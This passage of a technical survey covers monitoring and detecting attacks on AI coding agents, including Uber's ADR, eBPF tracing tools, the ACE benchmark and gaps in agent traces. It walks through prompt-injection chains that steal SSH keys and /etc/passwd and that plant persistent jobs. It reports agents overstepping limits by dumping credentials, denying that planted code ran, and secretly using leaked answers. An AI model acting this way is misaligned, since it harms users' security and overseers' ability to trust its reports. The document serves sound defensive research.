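The triage model is supposed to pass anything doubtful to the stronger model, but it probably dismissed about five attacks that the stronger model would have caught. Removing it would raise the cost per task from 2.4 to 3.1 cents, or $70 a day at 10,000 sessions a day. Reducing false alarms is a better reason to keep it. Two false alarms in 260 harmless tasks would be about 77 a day at that volume, and an analyst would have to read each one.

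Without the source code, ADR missed four more attacks. It also raised about five false alarms, presumably because the model could no longer confirm that an odd-looking tool was harmless.

How many false alarms a company will accept to catch more attacks depends on its staff, so it helps to see a detector's results at several settings. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that, in sessions with tampered MCP tools, one detector caught 86% of attacks with the false alarm rate capped at 1% and 97% with it capped at 10%.

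### What zero false alarms can establish

A detector with a low but real false-alarm rate can easily get through 260 harmless tasks without a mistake. If it wrongly flags each harmless session with probability p, the chance of no false alarms in 260 is (1 − p)^260. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/260) ≈ 0.01146.

So the test is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, nearly all harmless, that rate would produce about 115 false alarms a day. The real rate may be far lower, but 260 tasks are too few to establish that.

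Other researchers report this bound when they find no false alarms. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes a guard that raised no false alarms in 110 harmless cases, and gives an upper limit of 2.7%. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a system that blocks unauthorized web requests, reports no blocks in 1,732 harmless requests and an upper limit of 0.22%. To show that ADR would raise no more than ten false alarms in 10,000 sessions, Uber would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless sessions and get no false alarms.

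The calculation also assumes that the harmless tasks are independent and resemble real work. The tasks that GPT-4 wrote as variations on existing ones are probably similar to one another, which makes them weaker evidence than 260 unrelated sessions. On AgentDojo, ADR wrongly flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks, or 5.5%. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would produce about 545 false alarms.

### Ten months at Uber

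When Li and colleagues wrote their paper, Uber had run ADR for more than ten months, and it covered over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts reviewed the alerts and labelled 34% as true, 17% as true but not malicious, and 49% as false. Most of the true but not malicious alerts came from Uber's security testers, whose job is to attack the company's systems. The false alerts came mainly from long, complicated sessions, such as the analysis of a large codebase.

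Li and colleagues describe many of these false alerts as cautious referrals of difficult cases, not errors in the benchmark's sense, but an analyst still has to read each session. The 49% does not contradict the benchmark, because it is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless sessions that triggered an alert. If ADR raised 100 alerts a day, 49 would be false, or about 0.5% of 10,000 sessions. Li and colleagues do not report the number of alerts, so nobody outside Uber can calculate the real rate.

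The labels also don't show how many attacks ADR missed, because the analysts reviewed only the sessions it flagged. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) similarly warns against treating the share of blocked actions as an error rate, because measuring errors requires examples with known correct labels. Uber could estimate the number of missed attacks by having analysts label a random sample of the sessions ADR didn't flag, although attacks may be so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

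The most common true alerts were about exposed credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens). ADR found hundreds of serious cases, in 26 categories, where credentials had gone outside the company by accident. In their 2026 conference slides, Li and colleagues report that the system covers 30,000 devices and over 200,000 sessions a day. They call prompt injection "surprisingly rare in production", credit the model companies' work on the problem, and recommend no further action for now. Attacks would also look rare if ADR missed them, but it caught every injection in AgentDojo, so Li and colleagues may well be right about the common kinds.

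In practice, ADR has mostly found careless handling of secrets. It also detected staged attacks, including one much like the ticket example, in which a malicious email created the ticket. Li and colleagues set up that attack themselves, so it shows that ADR can reconstruct such a chain, but not how often it would do so if the attacker were an outsider.

### The missing comparison with EDR

Li and colleagues present ADR as a remedy for the blind spots of EDR, but they did not measure its claimed advantage over EDR. The three systems in their comparison are all guardrails that use AI models. They did not run an EDR product on ADR-Bench, and they don't report how many of ADR's alerts at Uber an EDR product had also raised. Testing EDR on ADR-Bench would have been awkward because the benchmark emulates the tools' environment, so an EDR sensor might have had little real activity to record.

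At least one of Uber's misbehaving agents set off EDR alerts. It could not log in because a certificate had expired, and it should have asked the user to authenticate again. Instead, according to the slides, it dumped credentials, set off the alerts, found SSH keys and used them to explore development machines.

Rules based on machine-level records alone can do quite well in tests. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system) of coding agents that used malicious "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts). Their general rules caught four of the five categories of attack, with no false alarms in 50 runs. By the same calculation as before, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that a detector needs the prompts to be useful, and the rules would have been a good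 fourth system to compare with ADR.

### Blocking before the damage

ADR's detector identifies attacks after they happen. In addition to the hourly wait for data, its analysis took an average of 18.5 seconds per task on the benchmark. A stolen password is still worth reporting a day later, because its owner can change it. But at Uber, the secret had often already left the company by the time an alert arrived, and there were soon too many of these alerts for people to review by hand.

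Uber added a hook to Cursor and Claude Code that checks each prompt before the software sends it. The hook looks for text that matches the format of known kinds of credentials and for unusually random strings, as keys and generated passwords tend to be. It uses no AI model, and it can block a prompt that contains either. Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different suspected credentials, of which 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. Nobody counted the credentials it missed, so its detection rate is unknown.

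This check deals with ADR's most common finding, but it would not have recognised the malicious ticket, which contains an instruction but no secret. It might also miss the SSH key in that example, because the key enters the conversation as a tool result rather than in the user's prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that fixed patterns fail when an attack can be recognised only from what a tool does or why the agent is using it. Outsiders can test the detector but not this layer, because the public release leaves out prevention and the Explorer.

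A model can also judge actions before they happen, which takes time and money. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) use a set of rules to decide when to call an AI auditor. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The agent waits only when a rule matches, while the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the preceding steps and gives a verdict. In October, Cisco released a language for writing sequence rules, as Townsend (2026) reports in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*.

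Zhang, Yang and Xu tested their system on recorded runs of agents doing office work, 81 of them unsafe and 68 safe. When the auditor checked every action, it flagged 66 unsafe runs and 8 safe ones. When rules screened the actions first, it flagged 59 unsafe runs and 4 safe ones, and the number of audits per run fell from about 8 to just over 2. The rules needed a lot of tuning, and with the initial version the system caught only 30 unsafe runs.

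The improvement in false alarms is uncertain because the counts, 8 and 4, are small, and the tuned system wrongly flagged 8 of 33 safe runs in a separate check. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes blocked the audit request, mostly when the trace was malicious, and the system counted each block as a detection. The runs were recordings, so the test can't show that the system would have stopped every unsafe run in time. The system stops an agent after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones, so damage may occur before the third "suspicious" verdict.

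Some of the misses came from gaps in the trace. The recordings identified browser clicks by the element's number on the page, without the button's text, so the rules couldn't distinguish "Cancel" from "Delete".

### Attacks as unusual graphs

Another approach is to analyze the pattern of activity as a whole. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the traces of a group of agents into a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and the messages and tool calls between them as edges. The traces are collected with Phoenix, Arize's observability platform, so the security software reads a debugging tool's data directly.

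An AI model then checks whether each agent keeps to its role and whether each message contains an injected instruction. The system also compares paths through the graph with a library of known attack routes. If a path looks suspicious but no single step does, a person decides.

One test used an email assistant with separate agents for classifying, summarising and answering messages. An attacker sent it an email with a malicious link and an instruction to reply and forward the message to another address. The classifier marked the email as low priority and suitable for an automatic answer, and the answering agent forwarded the link. SentinelAgent detected the attack from the instruction in the email and the unauthorized recipient. The route alone was not enough, because legitimate automatic replies follow the same one. He et al. tested two systems with a few attacks and report no false-alarm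 rate, so they have shown that the method can work but not how well.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much the graph contributes to detection. Zavrak trained detectors on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked MCP sessions from the RAS-Eval benchmark. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

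| What the detector received | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Graph with tool names, response lengths and a numeric code for the arguments | 0.64 |
| Graph with the text of arguments and responses | 0.92 |
| The text without a graph, simple neural network | 0.90 |
| The text without a graph, decision trees | 0.975 |

Nearly all the useful information was in the text. Companies that keep prompts and tool results out of their traces for privacy, as OpenTelemetry's conventions do by default, therefore lose most of the evidence such a detector needs. Even with the text, one of Zavrak's graph detectors caught only 37% of attacks that changed nothing but a tool's arguments. Swapping one file path for another barely changes the text, and arguments also vary widely between harmless runs.

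These scores may be somewhat too high. All the attacks in RAS-Eval targeted one model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognise that model's style. Zavrak found a similar problem in how researchers split their data. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test sets, the detector without text scored 0.90 instead of 0.64, because it had learned to recognise the tasks.

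The best-looking result for graphs has a similar weakness. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on harmless workflows, which it sorts into 150 typical patterns. The detector flags any workflow that is too far from all of these patterns, so in principle it can detect attacks nobody has seen before. It caught 82.7% of the 497 unsafe workflows in the ATBench collection and wrongly flagged 0.89% of harmless ones. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a product Google launched in September that also monitors agents for unusual behaviour.

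However, Skynet's harmless workflows came from a different collection than ATBench, one of household, science and shopping tasks, so the detector may partly have been detecting which collection a workflow came from. Zavrak tested detectors on unsafe and harmless sessions that both came from ATBench. His best detector on this test caught 61% of the unsafe sessions and wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but one would expect such a gap if the source of the data had made Skynet's task easier. Skynet was also weaker on indirect prompt injection, where the workflows look most like harmless ones, and its developers recommend adding checks that read the content.

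## Combining agent traces with operating-system records

Uber's ADR detects attacks from agents' transcripts, while the rules that Bühler and colleagues wrote for coding agents use only system calls. An investigator with both kinds of record could trace a suspicious upload to the tool call that caused it, and then to the sentence in a ticket that prompted the call. Matching the upload to the tool call is the difficult step, because the two records usually share no identifier.

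### Where an agent's account departs from the facts

A model's account of its work can differ from the tool calls it made. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call specified Ashburn. The paper proposes intercepting tool calls outside the agent and comparing them with the agent's own log. The comparison produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which falls if the agent invents calls or leaves some out. An ordinary trace that keeps tool arguments would have been enough to reveal the Montreal error.

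Tool calls can also differ from what happens on the machine. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in projects that contained a file with the same name as a software library, so that a program trying to load the library would run the file instead. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but the agents mentioned the problem in their final reports in only 13 of them. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. A trace would probably contain the commands that set off the planted code, since the agents issued them, but a command to run a test suite doesn't list every file that the test suite loads.

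A machine-level record can fill this second gap if someone can identify which of its events came from the agent. Wong and Chen call the obvious method, matching the two records by time, unsafe when several agents work at once, when they share a process, or when a command passes through a shell before the real program starts. They argue that a wrong attribution can do more damage than leaving an event unattributed, because it can blame one agent for another's actions.

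### System calls and eBPF

Programs make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever they open a file or contact a server. A typical log entry records the process, the call, the file or address involved, and the result.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Georgia and Amazon present four operating-system records from a staged theft. A process opens a file of cloud credentials, reads 412 bytes from it, connects to an outside address and sends 512 bytes, all in about five milliseconds. The records show that the theft happened, but not which prompt or tool call caused it.

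On Linux, many monitoring tools record system calls with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. A fault in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so the kernel checks each eBPF program before loading it. The kernel rejects a program if it can't confirm, for example, that the program will finish and access only valid memory (Cui, Gu and colleagues, *Agent-Warden*, 2026). Kernel modules, another way to add monitoring, are less safe, according to *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026).

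Administrators can attach and detach eBPF programs without restarting the machine. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that these programs can also monitor ordinary software libraries, including those that agents use to encrypt their messages. One tool can therefore collect both agent traces and operating-system records.

### How AgentSight joins the two records

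Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to do this. It works in five steps:

1. It reads the model traffic. Agents encrypt their requests with a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the library's functions for sending and receiving, and copies the text before encryption or after decryption. It then reassembles responses that arrive in pieces.
2. It follows child processes. Whenever the agent or one of its descendants starts a program, AgentSight adds the new process to a family tree. A filter in the kernel discards events from all other processes.
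3. It matches events by time, linking a model response to actions that follow within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
4. It matches events by content, looking for file names, web addresses and commands from the response in the arguments of later system calls.
5. It sends the combined record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

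In the ticket example, AgentSight would capture the model response that requests the SSH key. If a shell under the agent then started cat with the same file path a fifth of a second later, all three kinds of match would link the response to the command. This happens less often when a response only contains a request to run a script. The script's name would match, but the files it opens might not appear in the response, and AgentSight would have to rely on the process family tree and the timing. If the agent waits ten seconds for a person to approve a command, the command will also fall outside the time window.

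The main test was a prompt injection. Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a C program whose README sent the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, reading /etc/passwd, the system's list of user accounts, and sending it to an outside server as a supposed build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit the task.

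King and colleagues found that Claude Code also opens /etc/passwd in ordinary sessions, so opening it would not have been suspicious by itself. The upload was stronger evidence, and the captured web page explained why it happened. But the test covered only one attack, and it gives no false-alarm rate because Zheng and colleagues don't report how the second model scored harmless builds.

AgentSight also helped with problems unrelated to security. In one case, the second model detected an agent repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments. In another, the records of six coding agents working together showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked. Application traces could easily miss this because the delay occurs between processes rather than inside any one agent's program.

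Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows an agent by timing Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. Monitoring added 3.4% to the time for exploring a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a program. Three runs are very few when the agent may call its model a different number of times in each. But Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, ran three similar tasks five times each and measured slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, so a few percent seems about right for this kind of work.

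Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Some agents, including Claude Code, contain their own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the right functions inside the agent's program file. According to the tool's documentation, also by Zheng and colleagues, AgentSight does this automatically for agents it starts itself, but needs the file's location to attach to a copy of Claude Code that is already running. The eBPF probes require administrator rights and work only on Linux.

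AgentSight can't trace Cursor through eBPF, so it uses the session files that the editor writes instead. Because those files are part of the agent-level record, they don't provide the independent check that monitoring from outside was meant to provide.

### When several processes fit

The process family tree establishes that one process started another, but a match in time or text is only circumstantial evidence that a particular model response caused a particular system event. Zheng and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that their three kinds of match together "definitively establish causal relationships" between the two. They also did not check AgentSight's links against known answers, so its error rate is unknown.

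Wong and Chen take a more cautious approach in ExecWeave. It has an optional component that links a command in a tool call to a process, and this component makes no link when more than one process fits. It starts from the moment of the tool call and looks up to three seconds ahead, stopping sooner if the tool call ends or another command follows. Within that window, it collects every new process whose program name or arguments are compatible with the command. If s is the command and K(s) is the set of compatible processes, then

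φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and no link otherwise.

If two subagents request the same test program at the same moment and two copies start, both processes fit both requests, so ExecWeave links neither process to a request. A rule that picked the nearest process in time would make two links and might get both wrong. When ExecWeave does make a link, it labels the link inferred and non-causal and grades it D, on a scale where A means direct evidence from system calls.

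This policy fails when a process is missing from the record. If one of the two test programs finishes before ExecWeave detects it, only one candidate remains, and ExecWeave links both requests to it. Wong and Chen call this false uniqueness. They tested it by removing the correct process from artificial event records, leaving one wrong process that matched the command. ExecWeave could then link the command to that process. A much simpler rule, which accepted a process only if it was the sole match for the program's path, did just as well on all their test cases, so they don't claim that the more elaborate matching improves accuracy.

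Missing processes are common with ExecWeave's portable collector, which works on Windows, macOS and Linux by taking snapshots of the running processes at regular intervals. If a process runs for time L and the collector takes a snapshot every T, the chance that a snapshot falls within the process's life is roughly L/T, or 1 if L is longer than T. Wong and Chen measured the detection rate by starting short processes at random moments, 30 times for each combination:

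| Median running time | Snapshot interval | Expected from L/T | Detected, of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 (60%) |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 (70%) |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 (43%) |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 (100%) |

The simple formula fits reasonably well, given the small number of trials, except for the shortest processes at the shortest interval, where startup and scheduling delays probably matter more. If the collector detects each of two similar processes with a probability of 0.7, independently of the other, it detects exactly one of them

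2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

of the time. That is when false uniqueness can occur. Many commands that agents run, such as listing a folder or printing a short file, finish within a few milliseconds.

ExecWeave also has a Linux collector based on strace, a program that records a process's system calls as they happen. The collector doesn't depend on snapshots, but it still can't separate agents that share a process, as three agents did in a test with the agent framework AutoGen.

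The portable collector is incomplete, and it also slows down the jobs it monitors. It lengthened a tiny test job by a median of 408.8%, a medium one by 85.2% and a longer one by 62.3%. The first figure exaggerates the delay, since the job took less than a tenth of a second without monitoring and about half a second with it. But the longer job went from 4.1 to 6.7 seconds, and a company that monitored a busy build server this way would certainly notice the difference.

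### Effects that outlast the agent

AgentSight and ExecWeave look for effects close in time to a tool call, but an agent can also cause effects hours after it has exited. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows a malicious request to schedule an hourly job on Linux. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs a script that the agent wrote, and the script gives an attacker remote control of the machine. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, so the script's process doesn't appear in the agent's process tree. The script also runs after any time window around the tool call has closed.

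Cui and colleagues address this with Agent-Warden, which uses eBPF to mark processes and files that an agent may have influenced. It follows four rules:

- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file becomes marked.
- When a process reads a marked file, the process becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

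In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of two versions of the tool on two types of processor. The observability platform Langfuse recorded the same task but showed no link between the agent and the monitoring script. This was to be expected, because nobody had instrumented the monitoring script and an ordinary file doesn't carry a trace identifier.

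Agent-Warden's marks show possible influence but don't prove that data moved from one place to another. If an agent adds one line to a settings file that many programs read, Agent-Warden marks all of those programs, including ones that ignore the new line. It keeps the marks in memory, so a restart erases them. It doesn't record prompts, so it can trace an event back to an agent but not to a particular instruction.

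AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues built, tries to supply this last link. It reads model traffic as AgentSight does and gives each new prompt its own label. The label passes to the processes, files and network connections that follow from the prompt. In the scheduled attack, the script kept its label until the scheduler ran it, and AgentLoupe traced the resulting network connection back to the exchange in which the agent had written the script.

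In a second case, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and a later session carried it out. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues report only these two cases and acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

| Tool | Test | Added running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
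| AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Code, three tasks, 3 runs each | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | Claude Code, three tasks, 5 runs each | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Claude Code, three tasks, 5 runs each | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Repeated process and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| ExecWeave, portable collector | File and process operations, 10 to 30 pairs of runs | 62.3% to 408.8% |

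Any monitoring tool's overhead looks low in tests with Claude Code, because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. ExecWeave's test involved no such waiting, but that doesn't fully explain its high overhead, since Agent-Warden's test didn't either and its overhead stayed below 4%. Agent-Warden records fewer kinds of event than ExecWeave, but the gap is so large that the snapshot method itself probably causes much of ExecWeave's overhead.

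### Testing both records on the same attacks

In September 2026, King and colleagues tested whether a combined record helps a detector find more attacks, which none of the experiments above measured. They used a collection called Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), which contains 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and covers 17 threat models. The attacks came through tampered MCP servers, files, web pages, the agent's stored memory or the user's own prompt. Each session includes the transcript, the list of available tools and the system calls.

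Running each session in its own container (an isolated environment) with its own copy of strace avoided most of the attribution problem. In a check of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events appeared in the wrong session's log. The method attributes events to a session but not to a tool call within it. It also doesn't cover agents inside code editors or desktop applications, so a company could use it more easily for agents on its servers than for Cursor on its developers' laptops.

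King and colleagues tested ten detectors with three views of each session. The application view contained the prompts, tool descriptions, tool calls and results. The kernel view contained the system calls, and the third view combined the two. The detectors included decision trees, models pretrained on tables of data, large language models that judged each session, and small language models trained on ACE. The decision trees received only numbers, such as how many programs a session started or addresses it contacted.

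The most useful results are for unseen attacks. King and colleagues sorted the attacks into seven families, trained each detector without one family, tested it on that family and repeated this for all seven. For the language-model judges, they left the tested family out of the examples in the prompt. The average AUROC for five of the ten detectors, and for a set of standard security rules called Falco, was:

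| Detector | Application view | Kernel view | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (pretrained on tables) | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B (judge) | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (trained on ACE) | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (trained on ACE) | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Falco (default rules) | – | 0.572 | – |

XGBoost scored 0.988 with both views on attack families in its training data, so much of its success depended on having trained on similar attacks.

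Adding the kernel view to the application view improved all ten detectors, while adding the application view to the kernel view improved only seven and made Llama much worse. King and colleagues think Llama relied too heavily on details of the text that didn't carry over to new attacks. XGBoost's scores on the two views alone, 0.703 and 0.750, differ by less than the uncertainty in either figure, so they are weak evidence that one view is better than the other.

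Kernel data helped most with attacks that leave little in the transcript. These averages come from a separate test, in which the detectors had trained on attacks of the same kind:

| Attack | Application view | Kernel view | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent exfiltration through logging | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Retrieval reference injection | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Preference manipulation | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

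In **silent exfiltration through logging**, a tool reads a credential and writes it to a log while apparently doing its normal job. Neither action appears in the transcript, so a detector that relies on the transcript does little better than chance. In **retrieval reference injection**, a document that the agent retrieves changes what the agent writes. The manipulation is entirely in the text, and the system calls look much like those of a normal session. For attacks that manipulate the agent's preferences, neither the transcript nor the system calls were good enough alone, although ACE contains only 29 of these attacks.

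The typical attack in ACE is hard to distinguish from harmless work by counting system calls. The median session started seven programs whether it was malicious or not. The counts differ at the extremes, where the top 1% of harmless sessions started at least 63 programs and the top 1% of malicious ones at least 23,453. A detector that relies on such counts will easily find an attack that exhausts the machine's resources, but it could miss a theft that makes few calls.

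### Whether the labels favour kernel data

ACE counts a session as malicious only if the attack took effect, and King and colleagues often used system calls to decide whether it had. Of their 141 attack designs, 70 have a test that uses only system calls, such as calls that open a credentials file and then send data to a certain address. Another 57 have a test that uses the application record at least in part, and 14 have no test because they leave no signature in either record. So for about half of the designs, the label and the kernel detector's input come from the same log.

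This must give the kernel view some advantage, and the way ACE labels unused attacks may add to it. In 1,002 sessions, the malicious material was present but the agent never used the affected tool. ACE counts these sessions as harmless, and they make up 44% of the harmless class. A detector that raises an alarm over a suspicious tool description in such a session loses points, even though a security team might well want to know about the description.

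King and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they defined an attack. When they also counted the unused attacks and the attempts without a confirmed effect as malicious, XGBoost's scores fell to 0.536 for the application view, 0.580 for the kernel view and 0.709 for the two combined, but the ranking stayed the same. They didn't retrain the detectors, which had learned to treat unused attacks as harmless, so this check can't show how well an application detector would do if it had learned to flag them.

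A second check used only the 239 malicious sessions in which the main sign of the attack was in the application record. On unseen families, the small language models and the models pretrained on tables still did better with kernel data, and for the small language models the lead was larger than before. This is strong evidence that the labels don't explain everything. It is also rather odd, because kernel data ought to be least useful for these attacks. One possible explanation is that the system calls contain some by-product of how the researchers built their attacks.

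Llama's kernel view included the network addresses that each session contacted and the names of its temporary files. When King and colleagues hid most of these details and retrained the model, its score fell from 0.922 to 0.759. A strange address or file name can be good evidence of an attack, but real attackers would use different ones from those the researchers chose.

In the other test, King and colleagues applied the detectors to 592 sessions of a different agent, with attacks from families that the detectors had trained on. XGBoost still performed well, scoring 0.842 with both views, while TabPFN dropped to 0.662. They traced the drop to a single input, the count of files in the system's temporary folder. Claude Code always writes files there, but the other agent often doesn't.

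The case for combining the records is therefore stronger than the case for preferring kernel data. Every detector did better with the combined view than with the application view, including XGBoost, which never received an address or file name. The improvement could be much larger or smaller in ordinary use.

### Falco's default rules and commercial EDR

Falco is an open-source program that compares system calls with a list of rules. King and colleagues translated its default rules to work with ACE's data, leaving out those that needed information ACE didn't have. Every session, malicious or not, set off at least one rule. Claude Code starts shells, opens /etc/passwd and writes hidden temporary files during normal work. The rules treat such behaviour as suspicious because they are designed for servers that perform the same few jobs all day. King and colleagues then ranked the sessions by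 how many different rules each set off, which produced the score of 0.572.

This is a fair test of default rules that haven't been adjusted for agents, but not of commercial EDR. Sophos found that commercial rules can misfire on agents too, but vendors can write rules specifically for agents, such as the one that raised the alert in Elastic's tunnelling case. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists fields for the agent's name and the folder where its session runs. A company can use these to write a rule that treats a shell started by Claude Code differently from one started by a web server. The Falco project also has its own experimental tool for coding agents, which Grasso presents in *Introducing Prempti* as separate from the standard program.

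The trained kernel detectors in ACE don't represent commercial EDR either. They used a detailed system-call log from a container that ran one agent and little else, and most were trained on thousands of labelled sessions. An EDR sensor on a laptop collects selected events from many programs at once, and EDR products can also use the reputation of files and servers, which ACE's detectors didn't have. King and colleagues didn't run a commercial EDR product on their sessions, so the improvement from 0.750 to 0.850 doesn't show how much agent traces would improve one.

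## When a trace is incomplete or misleading

Operating-system records can supply steps that a trace lacks and expose entries that are wrong, but they can't show why an agent acted. A trace is **complete** if it contains every relevant step, **accurate** if each entry matches what happened, and **explanatory** if it shows why the agent did what it did. Any one of these can hold without the others:

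- **Complete only.** A trace of the coat request contains all three model calls and both tool calls, but it names the wrong model for one call and leaves out the messages.
- **Accurate only.** Every span is correct, but the shop's own function, which filled in "US" when the country was missing, has no span. The American policy appears with no sign of where the country came from.
- **Explanatory only.** A trace of the SSH key theft contains the ticket's hidden instruction and the upload command. It omits the process that the shell started, and it lists the upload as failed because the connection timed out after the key had arrived. A reader still learns where the idea came from.

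### Steps that never reach the trace

Most gaps come from code that nobody instrumented, including any programs that an agent's script starts. If the agent wrote the script itself, the trace probably contains the script's text, and a reader can work out roughly what it did. But operating-system records are usually the only way to find out what happened inside a package that the script downloaded.

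Some companies also store only a sample of their traces. This is worse than evaluating only a sample, which leaves the unscored traces available. If a platform stores one trace in ten, an investigator who finds no trace of a session can't conclude that the session never happened.

### Lost links

A trace can also break in two when a program fails to pass on the request's identifiers, known as trace context. Suppose one program puts a job in a queue without the trace context, and another program picks it up. The second program does its work normally but starts a new trace. The customer still gets an answer and the tests pass, so nobody may notice the break.

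In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such breaks throughout a large video platform. They classified 673 of 1,133 services in a July 2025 snapshot as having at least one. The true number may be lower, because they looked for calls with no visible parent, which is a weak sign of a break. Of the 1,088 such calls they examined, only 15.6% belonged to a request that had lost its context. More than half were background jobs or deliberately detached work.

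Long chains are especially fragile. If each hand-off preserves the context with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, a request that passes through eight hand-offs stays in one trace with a probability of

0.95^8 ≈ 66%.

Copying the context at every hand-off would not be safe. A retry that runs an hour later might inherit a deadline that has expired, and a job that combines work from several requests has no single parent. Dang and colleagues instead built an AI agent that replays requests, finds where the context was lost and proposes a fix for that particular hand-off. For 240 calls it repaired, the rate of broken links fell from 90% to 5%.

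Agents have the same problem as these ordinary web services whenever they hand work to another program, such as an MCP server. Wong and Chen give Weave's MCP integration as an example. Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that puts the trace context inside each message between agents. The receiving side restores the context and records which send matches which receive. Each record also includes a hash of the message, a short fingerprint of its text, so a developer can check whether the message changed on the way.

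Passing identifiers links records that both sides already keep, so a server that records nothing still adds no spans to the trace. If the work goes to another company's agent, that company may keep the spans on its own platform, leaving the customer with an identifier for a record it can't open. Even when a link is correct, the entries on either side may still be false.

### The wrong name on an answer

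Some trace entries are wrong because software fills in a field from the request instead of the result. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this could have misled people who tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. When a safety filter flagged a prompt in Claude Code, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task.

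Anthropic's log showed which model did the work, but a trace that copied the requested model's name into each span would have attributed the predecessor's work to Fable 5. Testers who used the API directly could notice the switch more easily, because they got an outright refusal unless they had turned on a fallback.

A trace can also accurately record a misleading message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes coding tasks whose solutions were left in the project by mistake, for example in a newer copy of the software. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. In such cases the final message is a poor guide to how the agent solved the task, but the tool calls would show it opening the file with the answer.

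### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Tool calls show that an agent opened a file, but not why. To find out why, people read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. The chain of thought explains an action only if it includes what determined that action, a property researchers call faithfulness.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by planting hints. They gave a model a question, then gave it the same question with a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switched to C, the hint had probably influenced it, and they checked whether it said so in its reasoning. The disclosure rate was

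disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers.

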